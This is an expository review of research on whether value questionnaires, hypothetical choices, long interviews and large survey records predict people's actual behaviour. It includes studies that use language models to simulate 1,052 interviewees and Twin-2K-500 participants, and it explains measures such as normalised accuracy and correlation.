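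The ratings by partners and acquaintances are a useful check because a respondent who wants to appear adventurous can exaggerate both her values and her behaviour. But partners see only part of a person's life, and they have heard her describe herself for years. Their ratings also summarise her conduct rather than record it directly.

Bardi and Schwartz had picked behaviours likely to fit the values. Skimina and colleagues used a ready-made list of 209 everyday activities, from washing dishes to buying shares. They asked 703 people in Poland how often they had done each in the past year, and about two weeks later gave them the 57 descriptions. Most of the correlations were weak. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.) Tradition had a correlation of 0.36 with saying a blessing at meals, self-direction in thought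 0.32 with buying books, and hedonism 0.26 with getting drunk. Only tradition and self-direction in thought had correlations above 0.30 with several activities.

When the researchers added up, for each value, the ten activities most closely related to it, the correlations rose to between 0.25 and 0.45. The average was 0.32, which corresponds to about 10% of the differences between people. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the ten activities using the same answers from which they calculated the correlations. If none of the 209 activities were related to a value or to each other, the ten that happened to correlate most with the value in a sample of 703 people would together still reach about 0.28. Chance would produce a lower figure for real activities because they overlap; people who bake also tend to cook, for example. Selection may still account for much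 of the weakest correlations, but not for much of tradition's 0.45, because several religious activities each correlate substantially with tradition.

Nine of the 19 values, including both kinds of benevolence, had no recognisable pattern of behaviour. Skimina and colleagues attribute this largely to the list of activities, which included hardly any from work and none that involved cooperation or conflict with other people. A second reason is that the same action can express opposite values in different people. One man may volunteer because he cares about his neighbours and another because he wants their admiration. Across the whole sample, these opposite relationships cancel out, so the correlation between the action and the value is near zero even though both men act on their values.

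### A week of reports by phone

Memories of a whole year are imprecise. In a second study, Skimina and colleagues used experience sampling, in which people report several times a day what they are doing, feeling or deciding. An app prompted 374 people in Poland, mostly young women, at seven random times a day for a week. They had 45 minutes to respond to each prompt. They first described in their own words what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes, then said whether they had chosen the activity and rated from 1 to 4 how important each of nine values had been to them during it. For benevolence, they rated how important it had been to help people they cared about.

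The participants answered about three quarters of the prompts and reported 13,873 activities. Skimina and colleagues left out the 31% that participants described as imposed by other people or by circumstances, assuming that these don't reflect a person's true values. That seems reasonable for their purpose, but it also shows a limit of any value profile, since these participants did many things they didn't feel they had chosen.

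The questionnaire measures what Skimina and colleagues call value traits, or what matters to a person in general, while the ratings measure value states, or what matters to that person during a particular activity. Skimina (2020) reports in *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure* that the typical ranking of value states differs substantially from that of value traits. In her example, people who rate tradition highly in the questionnaire pray more often, while people who rate caring for others highly do not. Yet caring for others becomes more important to people during religious practice, perhaps because they are praying for their families, and the questionnaire doesn't capture this change.

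The participants had also completed the questionnaire before the week began, so the researchers could test whether it predicted their later reports. The relationships were weaker than those with a year of remembered activities, which Skimina attributes to a week containing fewer occasions for each kind of activity. The conflict between openness to change and conservation predicted daily activities better than the conflict between self-interest and the welfare of others. Skimina and Cieciuch (2020), in *Explaining everyday behaviours and situational context by personality metatraits and higher‐order values*, also asked who the participants were with and how free they felt, so these records include some of the context that a questionnaire leaves out.

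Random prompts capture ordinary life well but often miss rare events. The researchers left tradition out of the nine values because they assumed that people seldom pursue it on an ordinary day, although it had the strongest links with behaviour over a year. Big decisions are also hard to capture, because few people resign or lie to a dying parent in any given week, and the phone may not prompt them at the hour they do. The method still relies on what people say about themselves, though they have much less time to forget what happened or revise their account of it.

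### Why one act is hard to predict

These modest correlations do not show that values have little influence. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, reviewed the research on attitudes and concluded that an attitude predicts behaviour well if both concern the same action, target, context and time. LaPiere's study had two different targets, since he asked about Chinese people in general in his letter but tested behaviour towards this couple on his visits.

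Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables That Moderate the Attitude-Behavior Relation*, asked married women several questions about contraception and found out two years later whether the women had used the pill. The women's attitude to birth control in general barely predicted whether they had used it, with a correlation of 0.08. The correlation was 0.32 for their attitude to the pill, 0.53 for their attitude to using the pill, and 0.57 for their attitude to using it in the next two years.

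A value such as benevolence is general in all four respects, so by the same principle it should be compared with a pattern of behaviour over many actions, people and occasions. Any single act also depends on mood, money, tiredness and who else is in the room. These influences vary between occasions and tend to cancel out when many acts are added together, whereas the value influences behaviour in the same direction each time. *The Stability of Behavior* (Epstein, 1979) showed this with daily records. What people did or felt on one day poorly predicted what they did or felt on another, but averages over about two weeks agreed closely.

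The gain can be calculated. If each of k acts has a correlation of r with the value, and any two of the acts have a correlation of c with each other, then

correlation of the value with the sum = k × r ÷ √(k + k × (k − 1) × c)

If a value score has a correlation of r = 0.15 with each act, and the acts have a correlation of c = 0.10 with one another, the score's correlation is 0.34 with the sum of ten acts and 0.45 with the sum of a hundred. The correlation rises even though the value's influence on each act stays the same. Adding more acts would raise it only slightly, because it cannot exceed r ÷ √c, which is 0.47 here.

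Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, obtained a similar result with conduct they observed. They measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a New England town, and over the following months gave them opportunities to sign petitions, collect litter and recycle. Attitudes correlated on average 0.29 with a single act, and 0.62 with the sum of all the acts. The sample is small, but the behaviour was real, and the residents did not know it was connected to the earlier survey.

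This means that, for an AI assistant, a value profile may be a fair guide to how someone generally lives but a poor guide to her single decisions, which are mostly what people ask for advice about. An alternative is to describe the decision and ask people what they would do, and researchers have tested this approach against real choices too.

### A choice between one mouse and five

The best-known hypothetical choices in moral psychology are trolley dilemmas. In the standard version, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a laboratory version. They showed students in Belgium two cages connected to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. After a 20-second countdown, the five mice would receive a painful but non-lethal shock unless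 the participant pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The machine was fake, and no mouse was hurt.

Of the participants who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button. In a separate group that only read a description of the situation, 66% said they would press it. People were thus about twice as likely to refrain in the hypothetical version (34% against 16%).

The participants had also answered a series of traditional trolley-type dilemmas. Their willingness to sacrifice one person for several in those dilemmas was related to how they felt and thought about the real decision, but it did not predict who pressed the button. This result matters more for individual records than the difference between groups. Bostyn and colleagues conclude that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting actual behaviour.

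Plunkett and Greene (2019) replied in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*. They argue that the experiment does not justify such a sweeping conclusion, and that trolley dilemmas are mainly meant to reveal the thinking behind moral judgments, not to predict what people would do in a real emergency. This is a good defence of research on moral thinking, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to use the answers as a record of a person's values, because that use depends on the answers holding beyond the dilemmas themselves.

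The negative result warrants caution for other reasons too. The earlier dilemmas were about killing people, while the real choice was about hurting mice, and someone who would refuse to kill a stranger for the greater good may be willing to hurt a mouse for it. The researchers also tried to predict a single act, which is hard to do. Only about 30 of the 192 people who faced the cages refrained from pressing, so a weak relationship would be difficult to detect.

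The fairest test of hypothetical answers would compare each person's answer to the question about the mice with her own choice at the real cages. The experiment doesn't allow that comparison, because the people who answered the question did not go on to face the cages. It does show that most people in both groups chose the same option, and that this majority was larger among those who faced the real cages.

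### Swiss votes on citizenship

Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) reached a much more favourable result in *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior*. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Residents received a leaflet with each applicant's age, sex, country of origin, education and similar details, then voted by secret ballot. Because applicants differed in these details, the researchers could calculate how much each detail affected the share of votes against an applicant.

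Years later, the researchers surveyed a representative sample of the same population, using invented applicants with the same kinds of details. Some respondents read a vignette, a short description in prose. Others saw a conjoint table, which lists each characteristic on its own line. Respondents saw applicants either one at a time or two side by side. The researchers then compared the effects of the characteristics in the survey with their effects in the referendums.

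The match was close, particularly for tables that showed two applicants side by side. On average, the effects estimated with this format were within two percentage points of the real ones. For example, if coming from one country instead of another had raised opposition by 20 points in the referendums, an error of this size would mean a survey estimate of 18 or 22 points. Students who answered the same kind of questions matched the voters less well.

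This is impressive for a topic on which people have reason to hide their prejudices. It may have helped that the real decision was much like a survey. The voters read a short profile of someone they often did not know, marked a paper in private, and faced almost no personal consequences whichever way they voted. The study shows that a survey can reproduce such decisions, but it provides little evidence about choices that require people to spend money, make an effort or get into an argument.

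The two studies also measured different things. The ballot was secret, so nobody could compare a citizen's survey answers with her vote, and individual errors may have cancelled out in the average, as they can in the World Values Survey. Bostyn and colleagues compared each person's earlier answers with a real choice that person made, and found no relationship. The Swiss result therefore does not contradict the one with the mice, since a method can be accurate for a population without being accurate for its individual members.

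### What brings an answer closer to conduct

The evidence is strongest for specificity. Davidson and Jaccard changed only how closely the question matched the behaviour, and the correlation between answers and behaviour rose from almost nothing to 0.57. The Swiss survey used the same details the voters had seen, while the trolley dilemmas differed from the mouse experiment in nearly everything except the numbers. A researcher who wants to know whether the woman would soften bad news for her father should therefore describe that situation in the question.

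Asking people to make trade-offs probably helps as well. A respondent can say that honesty, kindness and family are all very important, and she doesn't have to choose between them until a situation forces her to. Centring shows which values she rates higher, but not what she would give up for them in a particular case. Respondents who saw two applicants side by side had to weigh one person's better education against the other's longer residence, which may be why their answers came closest to the referendum results. The format may also have made them read more carefully.

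The evidence is mixed on whether real stakes change people's answers. The apparently real shock changed how many people pressed the button, but answers to the Swiss survey matched real votes even though respondents had nothing at stake. Real consequences should matter most when acting on an answer would require a large sacrifice, as when someone says she would give away a tenth of her income. Psychologists can add stakes by having participants divide real money in economic games, but the sums are usually small, and no laboratory can ethically recreate the situation of someone whose father is dying.

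Familiarity is the least tested of the four. People who have voted on applicants, or live among neighbours who have, know roughly how they react to such a leaflet. Hardly anyone has had to choose which mice get a shock, so participants who read the description had to guess how they would react. An effect of familiarity is consistent with both results, but the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate it.

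These features conflict with the purpose of a general value score. The more closely a question describes one decision, the less its answer helps predict other decisions. A benevolence score is too vague to predict how someone will act in a single conversation, but it may help predict how they treat people over the years. To cover both, a record needs answers about many specific situations, and collecting them takes far longer than the questionnaire's four to eight minutes.

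## Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

A long interview can cover many situations, and the interviewer can ask people why they acted as they did. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and tested how well a language model could predict their other answers and choices from the transcripts. They collected the data in the summer of 2024. For the November 2026 version, they repeated the predictions with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

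### An interviewer made of software

The questions come from the American Voices Project, in which researchers interview a representative sample of Americans for about three hours each. Park and colleagues used a script from outside their team so that the questions would not favour their tests, and shortened it to two hours. The shortened script has 99 questions, each with a time limit. Participants get just over ten minutes to tell their life story and about five to describe their political views. Other questions cover their neighbourhood, health, debts, work and dealings with the police.

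Only the last question, "What do you value the most in your life?", is directly about values, and participants have 80 seconds to answer it. An earlier question is probably more informative. For that one, participants describe a moment when several paths were open to them and their choice shaped who they became. They have nearly four minutes to tell the story, and then say whether they made a conscious decision or it just happened. An answer can describe a choice along with its circumstances and reasons, which neither the World Values Survey nor Schwartz's questionnaires record. Another question is about the illness of loved ones, so the woman with the dying father might mention her phone call there.

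Whether she would say more about the call depends on the follow-up questions. One program read the scripted question aloud, another turned the spoken answer into text, and GPT-4o either generated a follow-up question or moved on. Language models had trouble with very long texts at the time, so GPT-4o used its own short notes about the person and the latest 5,000 characters of the conversation. If someone said she had enjoyed nature as a child in New Hampshire, the follow-up might be about particular trails. If she said she was a dentist, the program would go on to the next question. Interviews averaged 82 follow-up questions, and participants spoke about 6,500 words each.

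Before the main study, the team ran 35 pilot interviews, ten of them with human interviewers. They judged the AI's transcripts to be about as good as the humans', and predictions of survey answers were equally accurate with either. But a pilot this small could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants in the main study also knew they were talking to an AI, which may have made some of them more open and others more reserved.

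### What the model had to predict

After the interview, participants answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on topics from government spending to belief in God. They also played five economic games for real money, took part in five psychological experiments and completed a 44-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The repeat provides the data on retest agreement that the World Values Survey lacks.

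Park and colleagues gave the model different kinds of information about each participant. The demographic version contained only political ideology, party, race, sex and age. A second version was a paragraph in which participants described themselves as they might to a stranger. The survey version contained their survey and personality answers, except the one the model had to predict. They removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated an interview question, such as whether the participant's mother had worked, which left 150. Keeping all 177 would have raised the interview score by three percentage points.

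| Information about the person | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error, personality traits (scale of 1 to 5) | Average error, games (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, random guessing | 35% | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| None, most common answer or average for the sample | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
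| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers, compared with two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

On the survey, predictions from demographics were hardly better than the majority baseline. Interviews and survey answers each raised the score by about nine points. The two tied even though the survey answers often covered questions closely related to the one being predicted. For instance, when the model predicted whether someone disapproved of premarital sex, it was given her opinion of sex between young teenagers.

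The interviews were more useful for questions about background, work, religion, class and well-being, and the survey answers for questions about attitudes, which is why the two together did better than either alone. Personality predictions also improved, and for those the survey answers gave smaller errors than the interviews.

With both the interview and the survey answers, the model's predictions also fit the individual better and a typical American less. To measure this, Park and colleagues had Claude answer the survey without any information about the participant. Predictions based on demographics matched these generic answers 75% of the time and the participant's own answers 61% of the time. Predictions based on the interview and survey answers matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the participant's own answers 73% of the time.

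The model still made people's opinions too uniform. The average correlation between participants' attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26. In the predictions, it was 0.57 when the model used demographics and 0.38 when it used both sources. An assistant that relied on such predictions would overestimate how often a conservative holds the standard conservative opinion.

Models trained on other participants' answers to the same questions did about as well or better. A method that combines many small decision trees reached 72.6% with ordinary survey answers and demographics, without interviews. Qwen3.5-27B, a language model that anyone can download and train, reached 75.2% with interviews and survey answers but only 62.2% with demographics. These methods need several hundred other people's answers to each question. Claude did not need those answers, so it could also attempt questions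 that nobody has answered before, which are mostly what assistants get.

### Two ways to score 72.8%

The study's first version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), reported an accuracy of 85% for the interviews. The figure did not mean that the model, GPT-4o, had predicted 85 of 100 answers correctly. It was a normalised accuracy, which Park and colleagues define as

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy ÷ person's retest agreement

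Normalised accuracy is calculated for each person and then averaged. In the 2026 version, GPT-4o's raw accuracy with interviews is 65.6%, and its normalised accuracy is 0.83. The small drop from 0.85 probably comes from removing the 27 duplicated questions. The main text now reports raw accuracy alongside retest agreement, which is clearer.

Claude's best result is 72.8%, and dividing it by 79.5% gives a normalised accuracy of 92%. This sounds close to perfect, but the scale is generous at the bottom. The majority baseline has a normalised accuracy of 75% (59.3 ÷ 79.5), and random guessing reaches 44%. To see how much the information about each person adds, it makes more sense to start from the majority baseline:

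share of the distance covered = (accuracy − majority baseline) ÷ (retest agreement − majority baseline)

With both sources, Claude covers 67% of the distance, or (72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3). It covers 50% with the interview alone and 5% with demographics alone. With the interview, GPT-4o covers 31% of the distance and has a normalised accuracy of 0.83.

Even 67% somewhat overstates the model's performance, because the model predicted answers from the same session as its information. When Park and colleagues compared the predictions with what participants said two weeks later, the score with both sources fell to 70.7%. If the majority baseline is about the same on both occasions, this covers 56% of the distance. The score fell by 1.6 points with survey answers alone but by only 0.9 with the interview. Survey answers from one sitting may reflect a passing mood or a habit of ticking certain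 boxes, which helps predict other answers from that sitting but not later ones. The 56% figure is more relevant to an assistant than the 67%, because an assistant always has to use an older record.

### What the model took from the transcripts

To find out why interviews help, Park and colleagues had Claude search 200 participants' transcripts for answers to the 150 survey questions. By its count, people had directly stated their answers to 10.5% of the questions and had said enough to infer the answers to another 31%. For example, someone who said she had been on disability benefits for 17 years presumably has no supervisor at work.

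The transcripts contained much less about opinions. On social and moral questions, participants had stated their answer only 1% of the time, and the model could find or infer it 24% of the time, compared with 70% for facts and behaviour. Some inferences about opinions also relied on generalisations about groups. For example, the model predicted one participant's view of the death penalty from her description of herself as very liberal, which a demographic profile would also have revealed. But even where Claude had found no basis for an answer, the predictions were about five points more accurate than those from demographics, so the transcripts must have helped in ways this count missed.

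A random fifth of the transcript, about 1,300 of the participant's words, was enough to keep roughly three quarters of the nine points that the full interview had added over demographics. When the researchers removed the other 80%, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Bullet-point summaries did better, at 68.7%, which suggests that the content of the answers mattered more than the participants' way of speaking.

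This doesn't prove that a 24-minute interview would do as well. A random fifth of a transcript includes topics from the whole interview, from childhood to debts, while the first 24 minutes would barely get past family and neighbourhood, so a short interview would need its own script. The test also measured only how well the transcript predicted answers to fixed survey questions. A woman's account of her dying father may not improve predictions of her views on government spending, but it could matter a great deal to an assistant helping her decide what to tell him.

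### Five games for real money

The economic games were the study's main test of how individuals behave. In the dictator game, participants decided how much of $5 to give to a stranger. In the trust game, they decided how much of $3 to send to another player, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. They also played the second player. In the public goods game, four people each had $4 and could put any part of it into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the four. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earned $6 if both cooperated and $4 if both refused. If only one cooperated, that player earned $2 and the other earned $8.

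Interviews and survey answers covering people's life stories, political views and personalities did not improve predictions of how much money they would share. The average error was 0.27 with demographics and between 0.28 and 0.29 with the richer information, and the differences were not statistically significant. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone did about as well, with an error of 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21.

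Park and colleagues attribute this partly to "hyper-rationality", meaning that the model's choices came closer to maximising earnings than real participants' choices did. Giving the model more information about the person did not change this. They also suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and what values they express, but not how these affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. For example, someone may sincerely describe herself as generous but keep the money when her choice is anonymous.

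The transcripts may also have contained too little relevant information. Claude examined 200 of them and found none that stated how the person would play and only 5.5% that gave a basis for inferring it. Training on other participants' choices reduced Qwen3.5-27B's error to 0.24 with interviews and surveys and to 0.25 with demographics alone, which supports this explanation. The model gave nearly everyone the same answer, so the improvement came from a better guess about people in general.

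It can beat the sample average because of how the researchers measured error. Suppose cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma counts as 1 and refusing counts as 0, and 65 of 100 people cooperate. Predicting the average, 0.65, for everybody gives an average error of 0.455. Predicting 1 for everybody gives an average error of 0.35, although it uses no information about any of them.

A model that predicts everyone will be more selfish than they are will also have a large average error, even if it ranks people correctly from least to most generous. Within each game, the interview predictions ranked people slightly better than the demographic predictions did, with an average correlation with the real choices of 0.11 compared with 0.04. The transcripts therefore contained some relevant information, but very little.

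The choices were also unstable. Participants' choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.44, so even someone who knew each player's lasting tendency exactly could expect a correlation of only about 0.66 (the square root of 0.44) with a single choice. That limit applies to any record, but 0.11 is far below it.

These results fit the earlier research, which found that general measures of attitudes poorly predicted single acts. Each game is one decision involving a few dollars and a stranger, and no interview question described a similar situation. The interviews might predict other conduct better, such as whether someone visits a sick parent, but the study didn't test this. Park and colleagues propose adding questions about hypothetical divisions of money, or records of observed behaviour such as everyday computer use.

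### Why people agree with themselves only four times in five

Participants changed their answers to about one in five questions after two weeks. The model was more consistent, repeating about 95% of its survey answers when the researchers ran it twice with the same information. The reason people change their answers matters for individual records, because if an answer was arbitrary, there is no lasting opinion for a model to predict.

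Political scientists have long argued about this. In 1964, Philip Converse proposed that many people have no real opinion on major political issues and answer questions about them more or less at random. He called these answers "non-attitudes". Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, object that decades of research have found genuine and fairly stable preferences among ordinary citizens, and that attempts to change people's opinions usually fail.

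In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that people have conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. When asked whether doctors should always tell patients the truth, the woman may think of her frightened father one week, and the next week of a doctor who once misled her. Zaller and Feldman asked respondents, either before or after they answered, what thoughts the question brought to mind, and counted the thoughts on each side. If they are right, a single ticked answer records only the side that was uppermost in someone's mind that day, while an interview can record both.

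Jenke and King found little evidence that badly designed questions also cause people to change their answers. They showed people the same choice between two hypothetical options twice in one survey, with other questions in between. On average across 53 surveys, 23% of respondents switched. The researchers then improved the wording of four questions from a well-known election survey, for example by adding missing labels and simplifying a question that covered two things at once. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on how many people switched. A poor question can still distort both answers in the same way, in which case they match but are both wrong.

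To test Zaller and Feldman's idea, Jenke and King asked the same question before both versions of the choice, so that the same thoughts would be fresh in people's minds. This made almost no difference. The result weakens the idea but does not refute it, because one question cannot control everything a respondent thinks of.

Jenke and King conclude that much of the inconsistency comes from randomness in human decision-making. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice and had them vote for four offices. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of people did not do so. Across eight such experiments, the average was 50.5%. These results are suggestive, but people who split their votes may have been hedging deliberately rather than choosing at random.

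The subject of the question also matters. Hout and Hastings (2016), in *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey*, examined 293 questions that the same people had answered in three waves. Factual questions, especially about demographics and religion, were generally more reliable than subjective ones. Park and colleagues used 131 of the same questions and found that people tended to change their answers to the less reliable ones more often over two weeks. Some changes may result from the survey itself. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence that taking part once affects people's later answers to at least some of its questions. Talking about one's life for two hours could have a similar effect.

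These explanations imply different limits on how accurate a model can become. Suppose people gave the same answer to yes-or-no questions 79.5% of the time when retested. In a simple version of Converse's account, 59% of the answers would be fixed and 41% would be coin tosses. The best possible model would predict all the fixed answers and half of the others, so it would also be right 79.5% of the time. But the retest agreement would be the same if everyone leaned towards one answer and gave it about 88% of the time. A model that knew which way each person leaned would then be right 88% of the time. Claude's 72.8% would be about seven points below the limit in the first case and fifteen in the second. These figures are only illustrative, because many of the survey's questions have more than two answers, but they show that we can't tell from the study's retest agreement how much more accurate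 a model could become.

### Participants, payment and access

A recruitment firm recruited the participants from an online panel of volunteers, using quotas to approximate the American population. The sample still had too few people who had not finished high school (2.3%, compared with a target of 10.6%) and too many Democrats (35.3%, compared with 27%). Everyone took part in English, so the study didn't test whether interviews work as well in other languages and cultures. By the firm's count, 1,458 people completed the first part, but only 1,052 also completed the second. If those who dropped out were less consistent than those who returned, the true retest agreement is below 79.5%.

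Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, $30 for the second round and up to $10 in bonuses from the games. If all 1,458 received the first payment, the total was about $119,000 before bonuses. Park and colleagues think such data is worth collecting when researchers can use it for many purposes, but not when the interview covers a different subject from the predictions.

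The researchers replaced names with pseudonyms, but the interviews are difficult to anonymise, so they warned participants that they could not guarantee complete anonymity. Participants have 25 years to ask for their data to be removed. They consented only to academic research, and the researchers have not released the transcripts or the simulations based on them. Academics can apply for access to the survey answers and the model's predictions, and the code is public.

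Several of the researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour, and Robb Willer holds equity in it. Jonne Kamphorst co-founded another simulation company, Prior Foundry. The study's design, data collection and first analyses predate both companies, but the revisions do not. The team registered its main measures in advance, but not the survey-based and combined predictions. It reports the failure in the games prominently. Other researchers can recalculate the scores from the stored predictions, but without the transcripts they cannot test whether a different model would make better predictions from the same interviews.

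## Five hundred survey answers each from 2,058 people

Outside researchers can't rerun the interview study because its transcripts aren't public. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected a similar amount of material per person with ordinary survey questions and published it as *Twin-2K-500*. Anyone can build digital twins from this data, and members of the same research group later asked the participants new questions to test how well the twins predicted their answers.

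### Four questionnaires in five weeks

Toubia and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and matched the sample to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. In January 2025, 2,509 people completed the first questionnaire. Two more followed at weekly intervals and a fourth two weeks later. The 2,058 people who finished all four spent an average of 2.42 hours on them and received $37 each, including a $10 bonus for finishing.

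The first three questionnaires contain 500 questions:

| Subject | Questions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | 279 | Traits, moods, self-image and some values |
| Cognitive ability | 85 | Logic, numeracy, financial knowledge |
| Reasoning errors | 48 | Classic experiments on biased judgment |
| Prices | 40 | Whether to buy a product at a given price |
| Economic preferences | 34 | Patience, risk, dividing money with others |
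| Background | 14 | Age, income, religion, party and similar details |

Few of the questions concern values. The clearest case is a scale of 24 questions about agentic values, such as status and achievement, and communal values, such as caring for others. Another 16 questions measure individualism and collectivism, and six measure "green" values. Together these make 46 questions, or 9% of the total. Including the scale on living with few possessions brings the count to 58. The other personality scales measure things like extraversion, anxiety, depression and the need for clear answers. The survey includes none of Schwartz's questionnaires.

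The record also includes little actual behavior. Participants said how they would divide money in several economic games, but everyone who finished received the same $37, so the choices apparently had no financial consequences. In two of the games, participants also wrote down their thoughts, and these answers are among the few in the record that might show their reasons.

The fourth questionnaire repeated the 88 questions on reasoning errors and prices. Participants' answers agreed with their earlier ones 81.7% on average. This figure can't be compared with the 79.5% in the interview study's survey, because Toubia and colleagues give partial credit for near misses:

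accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, answering 5 and later 6 counts as 0.83 (1 − 1/6). The retest also left out the values scales, so it didn't measure how consistently these participants answer questions about their values.

To build a twin, a program turns one participant's record into a text of about 128,000 characters that lists each question, the answer options and the person's choice. The same language model receives every participant's text.

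In the first test, the researchers withheld the 88 repeated questions from the record and had the twins answer them. The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random answers. A dozen variations, including some that used other models or a summary of the record, all scored between 68% and 72%. Some errors were large. When asked about a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death but prevents a flu with a 10% risk, about 45% of the participants refused it, but only 4% of the twins did.

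### Nineteen new studies

That test did not compare the twins with predictions from demographics, and it used famous experiments whose results the model could have learned in training. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) corrected both weaknesses in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which *Science Advances* published in 2026. Between April and June 2025, they invited the participants to 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and sharing news. In all, 1,784 took part in at least one. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, then had GPT-4.1, acting as each participant's twin, answer the same questions.

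| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 background answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record improved accuracy by only 0.014 over no personal information. Its advantage over the background answers was 0.002, which could easily be chance. It helped more with the correlation, which measures whether the people who give higher answers have twins that do so too. But a correlation of 0.20 is still weak. (Predictions without personal information can correlate with people's answers because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

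Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because most people give similar answers to many questions. Suppose four women rate from 1 to 7 how important it is to tell a sick relative the truth, and two models predict their ratings:

| | Real rating | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Woman 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Woman 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Woman 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Accuracy | | 0.92 | 0.67 |
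| Correlation | | 0 | 1 |

Model A is off by half a point on average, so its accuracy is 0.92 (1 − 0.5/6), even though it predicts the same rating for every woman. (Strictly, the correlation is undefined when all predictions are equal, but Peng and colleagues count it as zero.) Model B ranks the women perfectly but puts each rating two points too low, so it is slightly less accurate than random guessing.

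The record can therefore improve one measure and hardly affect the other. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the record, compared with background answers, raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91. An assistant needs both kinds of information, because it has to know whether a user cares more about honesty than other people do and how much she cares.

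The average correlation hides differences between topics. The twins did better on questions about personality, conflict and helping others. They did worse on politics and on questions where one answer makes a better impression than the others, which include many questions about values.

### Five ways the twins differ from people

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions. They had not registered these analyses in advance, so the patterns are less certain than the main results.

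They call the first one insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were also closer to the model's generic answers (a distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). As with the predictions of life satisfaction, the narrow spread alone doesn't show that the twins are bad at predicting individuals.

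Stereotyping means relying too much on demographics. The twins' answers were closer to predictions from the 14 background answers (0.132) than to the real answers. Peng and colleagues conclude that the model relied heavily on those 14 answers and made little use of the rest. This is plausible, but the same model made both sets of predictions, so its general tendencies would make them similar anyway. Removing the background answers from the full record would be a more direct test.

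Representation bias here means that the twins were more accurate for some groups than for others. They did better for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Part of this gap may exist because some groups are less consistent in their own answers. Park and colleagues could check this in the interview study because they had retest data. When their models were given both interviews and survey answers, the accuracy gaps by education and income were under three percentage points, no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency.

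The fourth distortion, ideological bias, covers more than party politics. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people than the participants' did, and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more favourable to technology, for instance more accepting of hiring algorithms and less inclined to treat targeted advertising as intrusive. An assistant with such a bias could attribute the model's opinions to a user. Park and colleagues found almost no liberal or conservative lean in their simulations, but a model's answers can be neutral between parties and still show too much trust in people or machines.

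Hyper-rationality means the twins knew too much and reasoned too well. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to show perfect knowledge. They also showed no default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a new scenario, though they showed a strong one in a scenario from a well-known published experiment. Peng and colleagues suspect the model had learned the published result. If they are right, tests with famous experiments overestimate how well twins imitate people.

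### What the 500 answers can predict

The weak results could be due to the model, or the records might contain too little information about the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues tested this with XGBoost, a decision-tree method like the one in the interview study. For each of 106 outcomes, they trained it on the answers of up to 650 other participants. The correlation between its predictions and people's answers was still below 0.29.

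The twins matched the correlation of XGBoost trained on about 180 people, which is impressive for a method that needs no answers to the new question. They matched its accuracy when it was trained on only about 75. Peng and colleagues conclude that the records have limited power to predict these outcomes. That is probably right, although 650 people are not many for learning which of 500 answers matter. The comparison also lacks a retest, which would show how much better any method could do.

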